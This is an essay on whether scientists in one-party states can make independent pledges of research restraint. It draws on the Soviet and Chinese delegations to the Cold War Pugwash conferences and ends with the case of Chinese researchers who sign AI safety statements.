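# Whether scientists in authoritarian states can make independent commitments to research restraint

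## What would make a scientist's pledge independent?

Research restraint means choosing not to do, publish or release research because it could cause serious harm. Scientists sometimes commit to it by signing a pledge, which is a public promise or joint statement with no legal force. Some of the scientists whose restraint would matter most work in party-states, where one ruling party directs the ministries, universities and academies. When these scientists sign a pledge, readers abroad wonder whether it is their own and whether they could keep it. Historians have documented cases from the Cold War. The current cases concern Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, some of whom have signed safety statements with Western colleagues.

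An invented case helps to sort out what "independent" could mean here. A chemist at a state institute in a one-party country finds a cheap route to a nerve agent. Together with colleagues abroad, she signs a public promise never to publish the method. Someone who doubts that the promise is really hers could be doubting any of four things:

- Belief: she holds the norm herself, and would think it wrong to publish.
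- Authorship: the wording is hers.
- Permission: she could have refused to sign, or could have signed something that her government opposed.
- Control: she can keep the promise if someone with power over her orders otherwise.

Any one of these can hold while the other three fail. For example, the chemist may have lost sleep over the method and be certain that nobody should publish it. Her conviction is then her own, even if the ministry drafts the pledge, tells her to sign it and keeps a copy of her notebooks in its safe.

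A scientist can write a pledge without believing it, as speechwriters often do. The ministry may want a promise in time for a conference and give her the drafting because her English is good. She writes every sentence, but she privately thinks the danger is exaggerated, cannot refuse the job, and would publish the research as soon as she was asked.

Officials often let a scientist sign a pledge because they are indifferent to it. If they have never heard of the research method it covers, they will not care what she signs. She may then add her name to a foreign colleague's text as a courtesy, without much of a view of her own or any means of resisting a later order. She may also be free to leave a statement unsigned but not to sign one the government dislikes, if the government tolerates silence but punishes contradiction.

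Control over a pledge depends mostly on practical and legal matters, such as who holds the notebooks and passwords, whether a deputy could do the work, and what the law allows. It depends only partly on the scientist's courage. If a fire destroys the only notes on a method covered by a scientist's pledge, and she cannot reconstruct the crucial step, no order can bring the method back. The pledge is then safe even if she signed it on instruction, in someone else's words, and without caring either way.

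A pledge's independence also depends on the form of restraint. If a scientist promises to stop the research, her director can give the project to another chemist, and the work continues even though she keeps her word. If she promises not to publish, anyone with a copy of the results can still publish them. Her silence may even suit a government that wants the method for itself. It can classify the work and have a military laboratory make the agent, so a neighbouring country is no safer even if she keeps her promise. Many pledges are appeals for governments to act. An appeal contains no promise for the signer to keep, so only belief, authorship and permission are in question.

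### When the scientist agrees with the government

A pledge can easily express both a personal norm, meaning a rule the scientist holds on her own judgment, and a state position, meaning the policy her government wants its citizens to defend abroad. A chemist may oppose publishing research on a toxic agent because she knows what it does to lungs, and the ministry may oppose it because it fears terrorists. She can be sincere even though the ministry agrees with her.

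Suppose two chemists sincerely pledge not to do research that their ministry also opposes. If the ministry changed its mind, the chemist whose pledge was independent would go on refusing, or at least fall silent, while the other would be persuaded by the new arguments. Until that happens, an observer cannot tell them apart, and the chemists themselves may not be able to either.

A government can also obtain sincere agreement by choosing who travels. Suppose an institute employs forty chemists, ten of whom favour a ban on publication, and the ministry sends those ten to the conference. They can sign without lying or being instructed, yet the delegation still delivers the ministry's message because the foreign participants never meet the other thirty. The signers' sincerity, even if it could be verified, is therefore weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

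### Pugwash and its rule of individual attendance

Communist governments did something close to this with the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from East and West have discussed nuclear and other weapons since 1957. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse 2020) traces the conferences to a statement that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. Eleven scientists had signed it, including Albert Einstein, but only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Eastern bloc. They warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race, appealed to governments to settle disputes peacefully, and called on scientists to meet.

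Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, on the estate of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting. Kraft and Sachse count four Soviet participants, while the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, in *British Pugwash Group*, counts three. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), the participants aimed to influence governments, keep a channel open among scientists, and educate the public. A five-member committee, including one Soviet physicist, ran the organisation between meetings and decided whom to invite.

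The Pugwash committee invited people as individuals. The Nobel Prize's profile of the organisation, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, gives it as a "basic rule" that participants come in a private capacity and represent neither governments nor organisations. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist and the organisation's secretary general from 1959 to 1973, described the scientists as "representing nobody but ourselves". British Pugwash (2025) still describes the meetings as off-the-record discussions among experts from different political systems who attend as individuals.

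A rule of this kind binds only the host. The committee could invite a physicist by name, but it had no say over what happened in Moscow or Beijing before his flight. Kraft and Sachse report that the authorities in the Soviet bloc and China chose participants they judged politically reliable, briefed them beforehand and debriefed them afterwards. Non-attribution, which forbids anyone to reveal outside the room who said what, has the same limit. It protects a speaker from the newspapers but does little for someone whose own ministry will question him when he gets home.

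The Western organisers knew all this. According to Kraft and Sachse, the organisers thought the Cold War mostly prevented scientists from setting aside national allegiance, but still found the ideal useful because it gave people from both blocs a reason to come and some loyalty to a group other than the state. They even valued the Soviet members' closeness to power, since it offered insight into the Kremlin and perhaps a way to reach it. Fabian Lüscher, whose research on the Soviet group Kraft and Sachse summarise, found that its scientists tried to balance loyalties to the party-state and to Pugwash that were sometimes in tension. That seems more believable than seeing them as either free individuals or mouthpieces for the state.

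The political scientist Lawrence Scheinman, whom Kraft and colleagues cite, questioned in 1971 whether Pugwash consistently qualified as non-governmental, given the official delegations from Communist countries. The organisation's independence is also separate from that of its delegates. In its charter, Pugwash (2026) describes itself as independent and lists governments among its funders, but neither fact shows whether a given delegate could have declined to attend or spoken against his own side.

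### Unofficial talks and expert networks

Pugwash became an early forum for what is now called Track 2 dialogue, in which people from rival states discuss policy without officially representing their governments. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981. The United States Institute of Peace distinguishes it from Track 1, in which governments negotiate, and Track 1.5, in which officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts. Track 2 participants usually know their government's position but are not necessarily expected to defend it.

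Peter Jones, who has written a book on such talks, makes a sharper distinction in the magazine Canadian Government Executive. He writes that people in a back channel carry instructions from their governments, while people in Track 2 carry none and should never behave as though they did. By that standard, a delegation that arrives with government instructions is closer to a back channel, even if it was invited to Track 2 talks.

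Jones also describes a problem that practitioners call the "Autonomy Dilemma". Organisers want participants to whom officials will listen, so they recruit well-connected people, often retired officials, whose thinking may not stray far from the official line. A group with few ties to government thinks more freely, but nobody in government knows or trusts it. Jones sees no easy solution. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista noticed a related pattern in the Cold War, which he named the "paradox of state strength". As Kraft and Sachse explain it, scientists in the Soviet bloc had less room to criticise their governments than Western scientists did, but easier access to the people in charge. A signer who has influence with a government may therefore have little independence from it.

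Expert agreement can also reach policy without any negotiation. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, the political scientist Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Its members share principled beliefs that give them a reason to act, causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what would relieve it, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project.

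Officials facing a problem they do not understand, often after a shock, ask experts what causes what. The answers can change what the officials take their country's interests to be. Members of the expert network who gain posts in ministries or international secretariats then build its outlook into routine work. If the network spans two countries, both governments may adopt compatible policies, each for reasons it regards as its own. This is the hopeful route for research restraint, because a personal norm shared by enough experts could in time become a state position.

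Haas thought such experts were more than servants of power. He argued that they would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. He also expected their shared beliefs to offset or outweigh the pressure to give senior policymakers convenient advice. Members give moral support to colleagues who hold unpopular views and make it harder for them to recant. His example is a group of corporate atmospheric scientists who stuck to their scientific beliefs about the ozone layer even though these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs.

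A company can dismiss a chemist, but a party-state can do much more, and Haas's argument is weaker there. Haas acknowledged that politics had captured science in Nazi medicine and in Trofim Lysenko's politically favoured biology in the Soviet Union, but replied that social pressures stopped both. However, Nazi medicine ended with Germany's military defeat, which is hard to describe as social pressure, and Lysenko kept his hold on Soviet biology into the 1960s. Haas also allowed that officials sometimes consult experts only to justify a policy they have already chosen and to have someone to blame if it fails. His four shared features describe what members think and what they work for, so a scientist could have all four and still be unable to refuse an order.

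The concept is therefore more useful here as vocabulary than as evidence. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, judged that the concept had not developed much beyond the 1992 volume, and that most research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists. Pugwash also fits the concept imperfectly. Kraft and colleagues think it resembled an international non-governmental organisation more than the looser network Haas had in mind, although it resisted registering with the United Nations as such an organisation until 1991.

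### What a rival needs to know about an AI pledge

AI researchers who promise restraint are addressing a competitor as well as the public. A laboratory that holds back a dangerous capability falls behind if its rival does not, so each side wants assurance that the other will hold back too. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Such statements are partly meant to reassure the other side.

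The four conditions do not matter equally to a rival government. Permission determines how much a signature reveals about belief. If a researcher would have had to sign whatever she thought, her signature is no evidence that she believes the statement. Authorship helps a little, since unusual wording or an argument that no ministry has used may show that the signers thought for themselves. But the rival worries mainly about conduct, and control matters most there. A Chinese researcher may be wholly sincere about not building a certain kind of system, but her sincerity will not slow the work if her employer can assign it to someone else.

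An independent pledge can therefore do very little to reassure a rival, while one that repeats government policy may do somewhat more. The rival at least learns what the government is willing to let its scientists say abroad, and the government has the power to enforce the policy. But the government can also reverse that policy, and signers who only ever repeated it will not warn of the change or resist it.

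An American laboratory that mistakes a promise made under instruction for a personal commitment may slow down while its competitor does not. A laboratory that dismisses every Chinese signature as scripted will miss the researchers who mean it, and will make it harder for them to argue at home that foreigners would reciprocate restraint.

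## How did the Soviet Union and China control the scientists they sent to Pugwash?

The American physicist Victor Weisskopf, who took part in Pugwash, wrote in his 1991 memoirs that the Soviet delegates always represented their government's positions, while Western scientists were free to speak for themselves. He still saw a point in the meetings, because the Soviet delegates were close to the leadership in Moscow and talking to them was a way of reaching it.

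Weisskopf could judge only what he heard at the conferences. Fabian Lüscher has since read the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee and personal papers for his chapter on 1955 to 1960 in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse 2020). He found a fairly regular procedure. Communist Party leaders approved the delegates, and the Academy of Sciences gave them written directives on what to say and what to aim for. A man who worked for the KGB, the Soviet security service, travelled with them, and the delegation reported to its superiors afterwards.

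### Approving the delegates

Soviet party leaders were involved even before the first conference. In April 1955 Bertrand Russell sent a draft of his statement on the hydrogen bomb to the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, the only Soviet scientist to receive it. Skobel'tsyn replied in June that he was cautiously in favour but wanted a meeting to edit the final text. The Presidium of the party's Central Committee, the small group that ran the country, approved his reply. The meeting never took place, and Russell published the statement in July without a Soviet signature. Any careful scientist might ask to edit a text before signing it, but because the country's leaders approved the letter, nobody can now tell whether the request was Skobel'tsyn's idea or theirs.

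In August 1955 four members of the Academy went to London to discuss Russell's statement. A vice-president of the Academy and a deputy foreign minister had initiated the delegation, and the Presidium approved its members without objection. The people proposing names presumably knew whom the Presidium would accept.

Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist, led the group in London and four of the first six Soviet delegations to Pugwash. The government had less need to tell someone with his background what to say. He had joined the party in 1932 and had been deputy minister for higher education before becoming chief scientific secretary and a vice-president of the Academy. He was often the link between the leaders of the party and those of the Academy, and he sent long reports on his travels to the Central Committee or even to Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader. The historian Alexander Vucinich, whom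 Lüscher cites, describes him in the early 1950s as the man responsible for carrying out Stalinist plans for the Academy.

For the first Pugwash conference, in July 1957, the Presidium approved Topchiev, Skobel'tsyn, the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin and Vladimir Pavlichenko. Officially Pavlichenko was Topchiev's translator and aide, but he also monitored the meeting for the KGB. His double role probably explains why some accounts count three Soviet participants and others four. He also went to the second conference, and later co-wrote several Soviet books about Pugwash. Lüscher does not describe what Pavlichenko told the KGB, so we can only guess how he affected the others, but a delegate who suspected him had good reason to be careful even in private conversation.

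### Signatures to order

On 2 August 1957, about three weeks after the first conference, the Soviet Central Committee decided to make use of the scientists' movement. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had suggested this, arguing that scientists' opinions carried great weight with the public. The Central Committee wanted extensive press coverage of Pugwash and a large conference in the Soviet Union on banning nuclear weapons. The Soviet participants were to promote that conference through their contacts abroad.

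On the party's orders, organisers had collected the signatures of 198 Soviet scientists by 13 August for a five-page statement calling for an immediate ban on nuclear weapons. The signers backed the Soviet government's latest proposal, a halt to nuclear tests without inspection, and welcomed Pugwash as a step towards discussing the dangers of nuclear war. The archive copy is dated 3 August, the day after the Central Committee's decision. Izvestiia and Pravda both printed the statement. On 16 August Topchiev and Skobel'tsyn published almost identical articles on the same theme, one in each newspaper.

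The conference opened in Moscow on 6 September with more than 2,000 scientists and scholars. Nikolai Semenov, who had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry the year before, told them he was happy that on atomic weapons the government "stands on the same point of view as we do". He made it sound as if the scientists had reached their opinion first and the government had come to share it, although the Central Committee had ordered the conference.

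The 198 signatures are poor evidence of how many signers wanted a test ban. Many probably did, since scientists in other countries were campaigning for one without orders. But a party that could gather 198 names in eleven days would have gathered about as many if half the signers had been indifferent. Lüscher mentions nobody who refused and does not describe how the organisers approached people. A Western reader of Pravda would have seen a long list of eminent names and could not have known that the text came one day after a Central Committee decision.

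### Directives for each conference

The Soviet delegation's directives for the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Canada in the spring of 1958, ran to twelve pages. Moscow briefed Soviet participants in all kinds of international scientific conferences, not only Pugwash. The delegation's main task was to "mobilize scientists to fight" for a ban on atomic and hydrogen weapons and an end to testing. The Academy also required the opening statement to describe the launch of artificial satellites as the start of a new era and to present the world with a choice between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. The first satellite, Sputnik, had gone up six months earlier and had shown that Soviet rockets could in theory reach any point on earth, so the appeal for peace also carried a threat.

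The Academy instructed delegates on science as well as politics. They had to say that stocks of fissionable material for peaceful uses did not in themselves endanger health or the environment, that civil nuclear installations were not dangerous, and that cancer, leukaemia and genetic damage were connected only with the arms race. In 1958 scientists still disagreed about the effects of low doses of radiation, and Soviet research on them had barely begun. Kuzin's instructions covered radiation even though it was his own field, where a foreign colleague who discounted everything he said about disarmament might still have trusted him.

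Kuzin may have agreed with them. Many Soviet atomic scientists were lobbying for more nuclear power and did not want to frighten anyone about it. It is also unclear to what extent the directives came from outside the scientific world. The Academy's own governing body formally issued them, although Lüscher treats them as the party's instructions. Topchiev was a vice-president of the Academy, so he may have helped write the directives he then carried to Canada.

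The directives reflected current diplomatic disputes. After American troops landed in Lebanon in July 1958, the Academy told the delegation to the third conference, that September, to get the participants to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East. It also wanted "propaganda of the achievements of Soviet science and technics". In 1959 the delegates to the fourth conference had to insist on a total end to testing and rebut Western doubts that underground or high-altitude explosions could be detected. Joseph Rotblat remembered the discussions there as "very heated", with Americans and Russians accusing each other.

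Lüscher warns that the directives are better evidence of what the party wanted than of what the scientists had room to do. Twelve pages of instructions suggest that the party was anxious, but they do not prove that anyone followed all of them.

The Soviet delegates, whose statements the state controlled, had no control over its weapons. The third conference, in the Austrian resort of Kitzbühel, ended in Vienna with the reading of a joint declaration to about 10,000 people. On 30 September 1958, ten days after the Vienna press conference, Khrushchev abandoned the halt to Soviet tests that he had announced in March and began a new series of explosions. He could argue that the United States and Britain had kept testing throughout the summer. His government also still favoured a general ban, so what its delegates had said in Austria remained official policy. But within a fortnight their words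 had proved a poor guide to how the Soviet Union would behave that autumn. Bertrand Russell felt the setback keenly and wrote to Topchiev, arguing that another Pugwash conference might help.

### Reports to superiors

At the opening of the Kitzbühel conference, Topchiev read out a welcome telegram from Khrushchev. He later told the Academy's governing body that the audience had applauded, but that some Western scientists took the telegram as proof that the Soviet delegates just "repeated the position of the Soviet government". He said his delegation persuaded them to see it instead as evidence of Soviet scientists' influence on their government.

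Topchiev's claim that Western colleagues thought he was a mouthpiece is easier to believe than his claim that he changed their minds. He had little to gain by inventing the first, whereas the second made him look persuasive and the Academy look important. Lüscher cites no Western participant who confirms the second claim.

Much of what historians know about the Soviet delegation comes from reports of this kind. The delegates wrote them for the people who would decide whether they could travel again, and had to show both that they had conceded nothing and that the trip had been worth making. After the first conference Topchiev reported fierce disagreements with the Americans, without giving details, and added that scientists with different political convictions could find "a common language". Lüscher uses the historian Stephen Kotkin's phrase "speaking bolshevik" for the skill of expressing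 loyalty to the party through the right vocabulary, which delegates had to master if they wanted to keep meeting foreigners.

A delegate's own report cannot show whether he departed from the Soviet position in private. If he had admitted over dinner that some inspection of test sites would be reasonable, he would still report that he had defended the Soviet position throughout, just as a delegate who really had done so would. The same problem applies to Topchiev's notes of a conversation with Russell in Wales in October 1956, two days after the Hungarian uprising began. Russell asked him what he thought of events in Hungary, and Topchiev recorded replying that he could not say because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other. He may have said exactly that, or he may have said something franker and left it out.

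Public and internal accounts differ most clearly for the sixth conference, which met in Moscow in November and December 1960. In their public statement, the participants said the discussions "proceeded in a cordial and constructive atmosphere". But the Soviet delegation told its superiors that arguments with the Americans and American accusations had shaped the conference from the start. It named the American biochemist Paul Doty among those who repeatedly provoked disputes.

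The internal report is not necessarily more accurate than the public one. Pugwash had reason to play down disagreement, but the Soviet delegates had reason to exaggerate it, because a quarrel with an American showed that they had not given way. There probably were serious arguments, since Rotblat, who was not writing for the Central Committee, reported them at the conference the year before, but it is unclear how much of the conference they took up. After an unofficial meeting of Soviet and American scientists that followed the conference, the Soviet side described the talks as candid and constructive, while again assuring the party that it had kept to the party line and that the Americans were politically biased.

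Petrova (2025), in *The 1960 Pugwash Conference in Moscow in the Context of the Cultural Diplomacy of the Soviet Union*, an article in Russian, reached a similar view of the formal positions. She found that the Soviet delegation's arguments in Moscow fully matched the party's guidelines, which called for general and complete disarmament and an end to tests. She concluded that the government tried to use scientists as agents to improve the country's image. However, her evidence consists of office documents and the Soviet press, so it shares some of the weakness of Lüscher's, because people were unlikely to record a deviation from the guidelines in a file that the party would read.

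### "Overlapping loyalties"

Lüscher thinks Weisskopf perhaps underestimated how many purposes his Soviet colleagues had. Lüscher describes their position between the party-state and Pugwash as one of "overlapping loyalties". Topchiev and the others, like their foreign colleagues, believed that scientists had a duty to speak about nuclear war. But as Soviet citizens they would not, or could not, separate this duty from their government's foreign policy. In Topchiev's speeches, a scientist's social responsibility included helping to build communism.

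Lüscher gives the example of Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian-born American physicist who had helped start the atomic bomb project and then campaigned for arms control. In September 1959 Szilárd wrote to Khrushchev and enclosed his latest Pugwash paper, in which he argued for a stable balance of terror between the two sides. Both the letter and the paper went through Topchiev, who passed the paper to the Central Committee with a note calling part of it "a cynical price list of cities liable for mutual annihilation" and advising against publishing it in the Soviet press. He explained that if a newspaper printed it, the editors would have to add a sharp criticism, which would hardly help relations with a Pugwash participant.

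Lüscher sees Topchiev as a mediator who used the little freedom he had to make his own view known to the leadership. That seems fair, but Topchiev was also acting as a censor. In one short letter, he spared a colleague a public attack and kept that colleague's argument from Soviet readers. It is hard to say which loyalty he was serving, and he may not have felt that he had to choose. In 1958 he had also taken Khrushchev a proposal from Szilárd for private talks between Soviet and American scientists.

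Weisskopf and Lüscher disagree less than they first appear to. Weisskopf was describing the positions that Soviet delegates took, and Lüscher's archival evidence largely supports his description. None of the episodes Lüscher recounts from 1955 to 1960 shows a Soviet delegate openly contradicting a directive. Lüscher is writing about the delegates' motives and what they did with their access once they were home. Weisskopf's word "always" is probably too strong for conversations in corridors and at meals, but Lüscher concedes that little evidence of those survives. Weisskopf also claims that Western scientists were free to say what they liked, but he leaves out the pressure that American officials put on Pugwash.

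These findings may not apply to the whole Cold War. Topchiev died in December 1962, and the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov took over the group in 1964. According to Lüscher, Soviet participants found more ways to set their own agenda under Millionshchikov.

### A refusal in 1986

The Soviet authorities could also decide which foreigners entered the country. In February 1986 Martin Kaplan, by then secretary general of Pugwash, tried to arrange for the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to visit Sverdlovsk, where people had died of anthrax in 1979. The American government suspected a leak from a biological weapons plant. Kaplan (1986) wrote to a professor at the State Committee for Science and Technology in Moscow, proposing that Meselson come with an interpreter and one of three eminent colleagues, who included Paul Doty, whom the Soviet delegation had reported as a troublemaker in 1960.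 Kaplan argued that the visit would have "a very beneficial effect on U.S. attitudes", and Meselson was willing to come to Moscow alone first to settle the details.

Kaplan gave the Pugwash office's letter to Vladimir Pavlichenko, who was about to return to Moscow from Geneva. Pavlichenko had watched the first Pugwash conference for the KGB, and nearly thirty years after it he was still in contact with the office.

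The Academy answered in May. Fokin (1986), an academician, wrote that he did not consider it "expedient" to organise the trip "because of a lack of questions for discussion". Meselson obviously had questions, so this was a polite way of refusing to discuss them. The letter does not show what Fokin himself thought or who made the decision. Most governments would be reluctant to let foreign specialists inspect a suspected weapons accident, so a single refusal is weak evidence about ordinary scientific contacts. It does show how little Pugwash could do when a Soviet institution refused to discuss the subject that foreigners most wanted to raise. Pugwash's secretary general could vouch for the visitors and appeal to better relations between the superpowers, but he still needed the Academy's permission.

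### China's delegates

China controlled its scientists much as the Soviet Union did, but it often sent only one. *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (Barrett 2018) covers the years 1957 to 1964, using newly available Chinese archives. High-ranking Chinese Communist Party officials were directly involved in choosing the scientists, shaping their message and setting their objectives. They wanted the delegates to win over potentially sympathetic foreign scientists and show solidarity with the Soviet Union. In 1960 they may also have wanted to open a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration.

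Chinese officials relied most on Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University. He went to the first conference in 1957, was the only Chinese participant at the second and fourth, and led the delegation to Moscow in 1960. In his chapter for Kraft and Sachse's book, Barrett reports that foreign relations officials selected Zhou, prepared him and debriefed him afterwards. Unlike Topchiev, Zhou was not yet a party member when he first went to Pugwash (he joined in 1959), so officials evidently did not require him to be one. He had already done years of foreign affairs work, through which Premier Zhou Enlai knew him.

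The delegates kept a little freedom because officials could not do the talking for them. Barrett (2022), in *Between Pugwash and the Party-State*, writes that foreign-policy makers expected scientists to act as agents of the state when they dealt with foreigners. But because the scientists held the conversations at meetings abroad, they had some say in how those conversations went and how they reported them. When Zhou was the only Chinese participant in the room, officials in Beijing presumably depended heavily on his own account of what he had said. Historians have the least evidence about the situations in which he had the most freedom, and the same is true of the Soviet delegates.

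According to a review of Barrett's book *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, Barrett presents Zhou and his peers mainly as emissaries of the state, but also argues that meetings abroad gave them real chances for scientific exchange, such as lectures on their own research. A physicist might well accept a foreign ministry briefing in order to hear what physicists elsewhere were doing.

### Why China left

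Officials in Beijing turned against Pugwash some months before the 1960 Moscow conference. Barrett found that they thought Soviet, American and British interests dominated it and that it was harder to use for Chinese purposes than other international organisations. China sent a delegation to Moscow mainly to keep up the appearance of cooperation with the Soviet Union, which mattered less as the two governments fell out. China was also beginning to build its own atomic bomb.

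Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who had paid for the first conference, was a smaller cause of friction. His pro-Soviet statements embarrassed American members of Pugwash, who publicly distanced themselves from him in 1960. Chinese officials liked him because he argued for engagement with their country. Two years later they were still citing the episode as proof that "reactionary" Americans ran the conferences.

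Barrett (2022), in *'Friends and Comrades, We Fight against Imperialism'*, describes China's withdrawal from Pugwash as part of a wider change in Chinese science diplomacy. In the 1950s China had used scientists to build ties with sympathetic foreigners in international bodies. This worked less well once China and the Soviet Union were openly competing for influence there.

In October 1960, Zhou and a colleague sent the foreign affairs authorities a document supporting the decision to leave Pugwash. Barrett suspects that this reflected the political climate in Beijing more than Zhou's own belief. The document alone cannot settle the matter, because an official scientist would have had good reason to write it whether he loved Pugwash or was tired of it. Zhou's later behaviour supports Barrett's suspicion, but it came many years afterwards and in very different conditions.

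No Chinese scientist attended a Pugwash conference for the next twenty-five years. The organisers kept sending invitations and at first received no answer. In 1965 the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin and several Americans planned a small meeting in Ghana where nobody would mention Pugwash, hoping that Chinese scientists could come. A coup in Ghana ended the plan in February 1966, and Barrett doubts that Beijing would have agreed anyway.

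### What Zhou wrote and what he said

In February 1977 Hodgkin, by then president of Pugwash, wrote personally to Zhou and asked him to come to that year's conference. She hoped a private letter would bypass the bureaucracy, but Barrett points out that officials handled all of Zhou's foreign correspondence. Zhou replied that he would have no chance to go abroad that year because he was busy repairing the damage done to education by the Gang of Four, a radical faction that had just lost power. He had been using much the same language in the Chinese press.

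In early 1979 China invaded northern Vietnam, after Vietnam had invaded China's ally Cambodia. Moisei Markov, who chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee, urged Pugwash's leaders to appeal directly to the Chinese government, and told them that the ideology of China's leaders "utterly contradicts" the aims of Pugwash. Pugwash's leaders declined to take sides and instead proposed a private meeting of scientists from the countries involved. Zhou replied by letter in May, insisting that any meeting deal only with the conflict between Vietnam and Cambodia, which left out China's own invasion. The meeting never took place.

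Two months later Zhou visited CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, with a group of senior scientists. On 13 July Kaplan met him in the canteen, in an encounter that Kaplan and Weisskopf had arranged to look accidental. Zhou took Kaplan aside, supposedly to explain that his schedule was too full for a meeting, and talked to him for less than eight minutes. He said that China's return would cause great difficulties for the host country and for Pugwash at that moment, but that China might soon come back to one of the large conferences. He advised against meetings on a single political issue. He thought large physics conferences would be better for informal conversation, preferably between China and one other country at a time.

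In person, Zhou was practical and helpful, and he volunteered advice on getting round the obstacles he had presented as final in his letters. His daughter later recalled that he had hoped to see Kaplan on a trip to Italy the month before and was disappointed to miss him. This evidence is about as close as anyone has come to knowing Zhou's own opinion of Pugwash. But the only record of the conversation is Kaplan's summary for his colleagues, who badly wanted China back. Zhou was also abroad on official business and told Kaplan nothing that would have harmed his government.

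China returned six years later, at a large conference, as Zhou had said it might. In July 1985 Zhou, then in his eighties, led a delegation to Campinas in Brazil. It included Huang Zuqia, a physicist who had worked on China's hydrogen bomb, and Zhu Shanqing, from an association with ties to the Communist Party's foreign affairs department. The Chinese embassy sent an observer. The trip was part of a wider government campaign to advertise China's commitment to peace before the United Nations' International Year of Peace in 1986. Zhou gave one of the speeches marking thirty years since Russell's statement, which China had chosen not to respond to in 1955. He spent most of it on Chinese policy, including the argument China had used since its first nuclear test in 1964, that its weapons served to break the superpowers' monopoly.

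## Did Soviet scientists ever change their government's position?

In June 1958 Aleksandr Topchiev, who usually led the Soviet delegation to Pugwash, sent Khrushchev a proposal to invite American scientists from the second Pugwash conference to Moscow for unofficial talks (Lüscher, 2020). He had the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear programme, and Efim Slavskii, the minister responsible for nuclear research and development. They attached a memorandum on subjects from troop reductions to international trade, in which they compared the world to a split atom and argued that tensions would ease if scientists and ideas could cross the divide more freely. On 17 June the party Presidium agreed and told them to prepare the paperwork.

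The Americans did not come that year. Leo Szilárd, who had proposed the talks, kept pressing for them, and in August 1960 Topchiev told him that the Academy of Sciences would host them. The talks followed the Pugwash conference in Moscow at the end of 1960 and grew into the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller and more private forum. Two of the Soviet participants told their superiors they feared that the American government and press would obstruct such contacts.

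Scientists could evidently get a favourable answer from Khrushchev's circle. But they had asked only for a meeting, which did not require anyone to give up a weapon or admit a foreign inspector, and one of the people asking was a government minister. Missile defence is a harder test of scientists' influence, because American scientists wanted the Soviet Union to give up something it was already developing.

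### The case against missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is meant to destroy an incoming nuclear missile before it lands. Both superpowers were working on ABMs in the early 1960s. American scientists came to think that these harmless-sounding weapons were dangerous, for two reasons. Rani explains both in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study based largely on Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*.

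The first concerned the arms race. The cheapest way to counter a missile defence is to build more warheads. Suppose a country wants to be sure that 100 of its warheads would get through, and its rival builds a system that can stop 200. The country now needs 300. The rival then wants a bigger system, and both have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

The second concerned a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and can intercept 200. A side that waits to be attacked may face all 1,000. If it strikes first and destroys 800 of the enemy's warheads on the ground, the enemy can fire back only 200, and it might intercept them all. Each side would then have a reason to fire first, and would know that the other did too. Without defences, the surviving 200 would devastate the attacker.

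This second argument would have sounded strange in Moscow. The Soviet military still planned to strike first if it believed an American attack was coming, so its planners had little reason to object to a weapon for rewarding a first strike.

### From "completely crazy" to "not so crazy"

In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, a recorded interview, the American physicist Murray Gell-Mann describes the Pugwash meeting in India in January 1964. He had written a paper with Carl Kaysen and Jack Ruina on the dangers of defending cities against missiles, and the Americans showed it to the Soviet delegation before anyone else, as a courtesy. The Soviets replied that if their government adopted a policy of leaving cities undefended, it "would not receive a single vote at the next election". The Americans covered their mouths and tried not to laugh. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who took over the Soviet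 Pugwash group that year, called the idea completely crazy.

A few months later, Millionshchikov sat down at Gell-Mann's table in the cafeteria at Dubna, a Soviet research town north of Moscow. He reminded Gell-Mann of the paper and what he had said about it, then added, "Well, it's not so crazy", and went back to Moscow. Gell-Mann concluded that Millionshchikov had apparently made the trip only to say this, and that somebody had got the idea into the Soviet establishment.

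Millionshchikov had more than one chance to hear the argument. The archive guide to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)* records that the study group met off the record for two weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964 and discussed anti-missile systems, among other subjects. According to Rani, two American scientists who knew Millionshchikov before and after he changed his mind credited informal meetings like this one with changing it. She thinks such meetings were crucial because they gave the Americans enough contact to persuade their Soviet colleagues, and that they were possible only because of connections Pugwash had helped create.

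Gell-Mann's story does not settle what Millionshchikov believed. He may have traveled to another town to deliver one sentence because he had changed his mind, or because his superiors sent him. If they sent him, the sentence is better evidence of discussions in Moscow than of his own opinion. The American authors had government ties too. Kaysen had just been deputy to the president's national security adviser, and Ruina had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, so Soviet delegates could reasonably have taken their paper for a hint from Washington.

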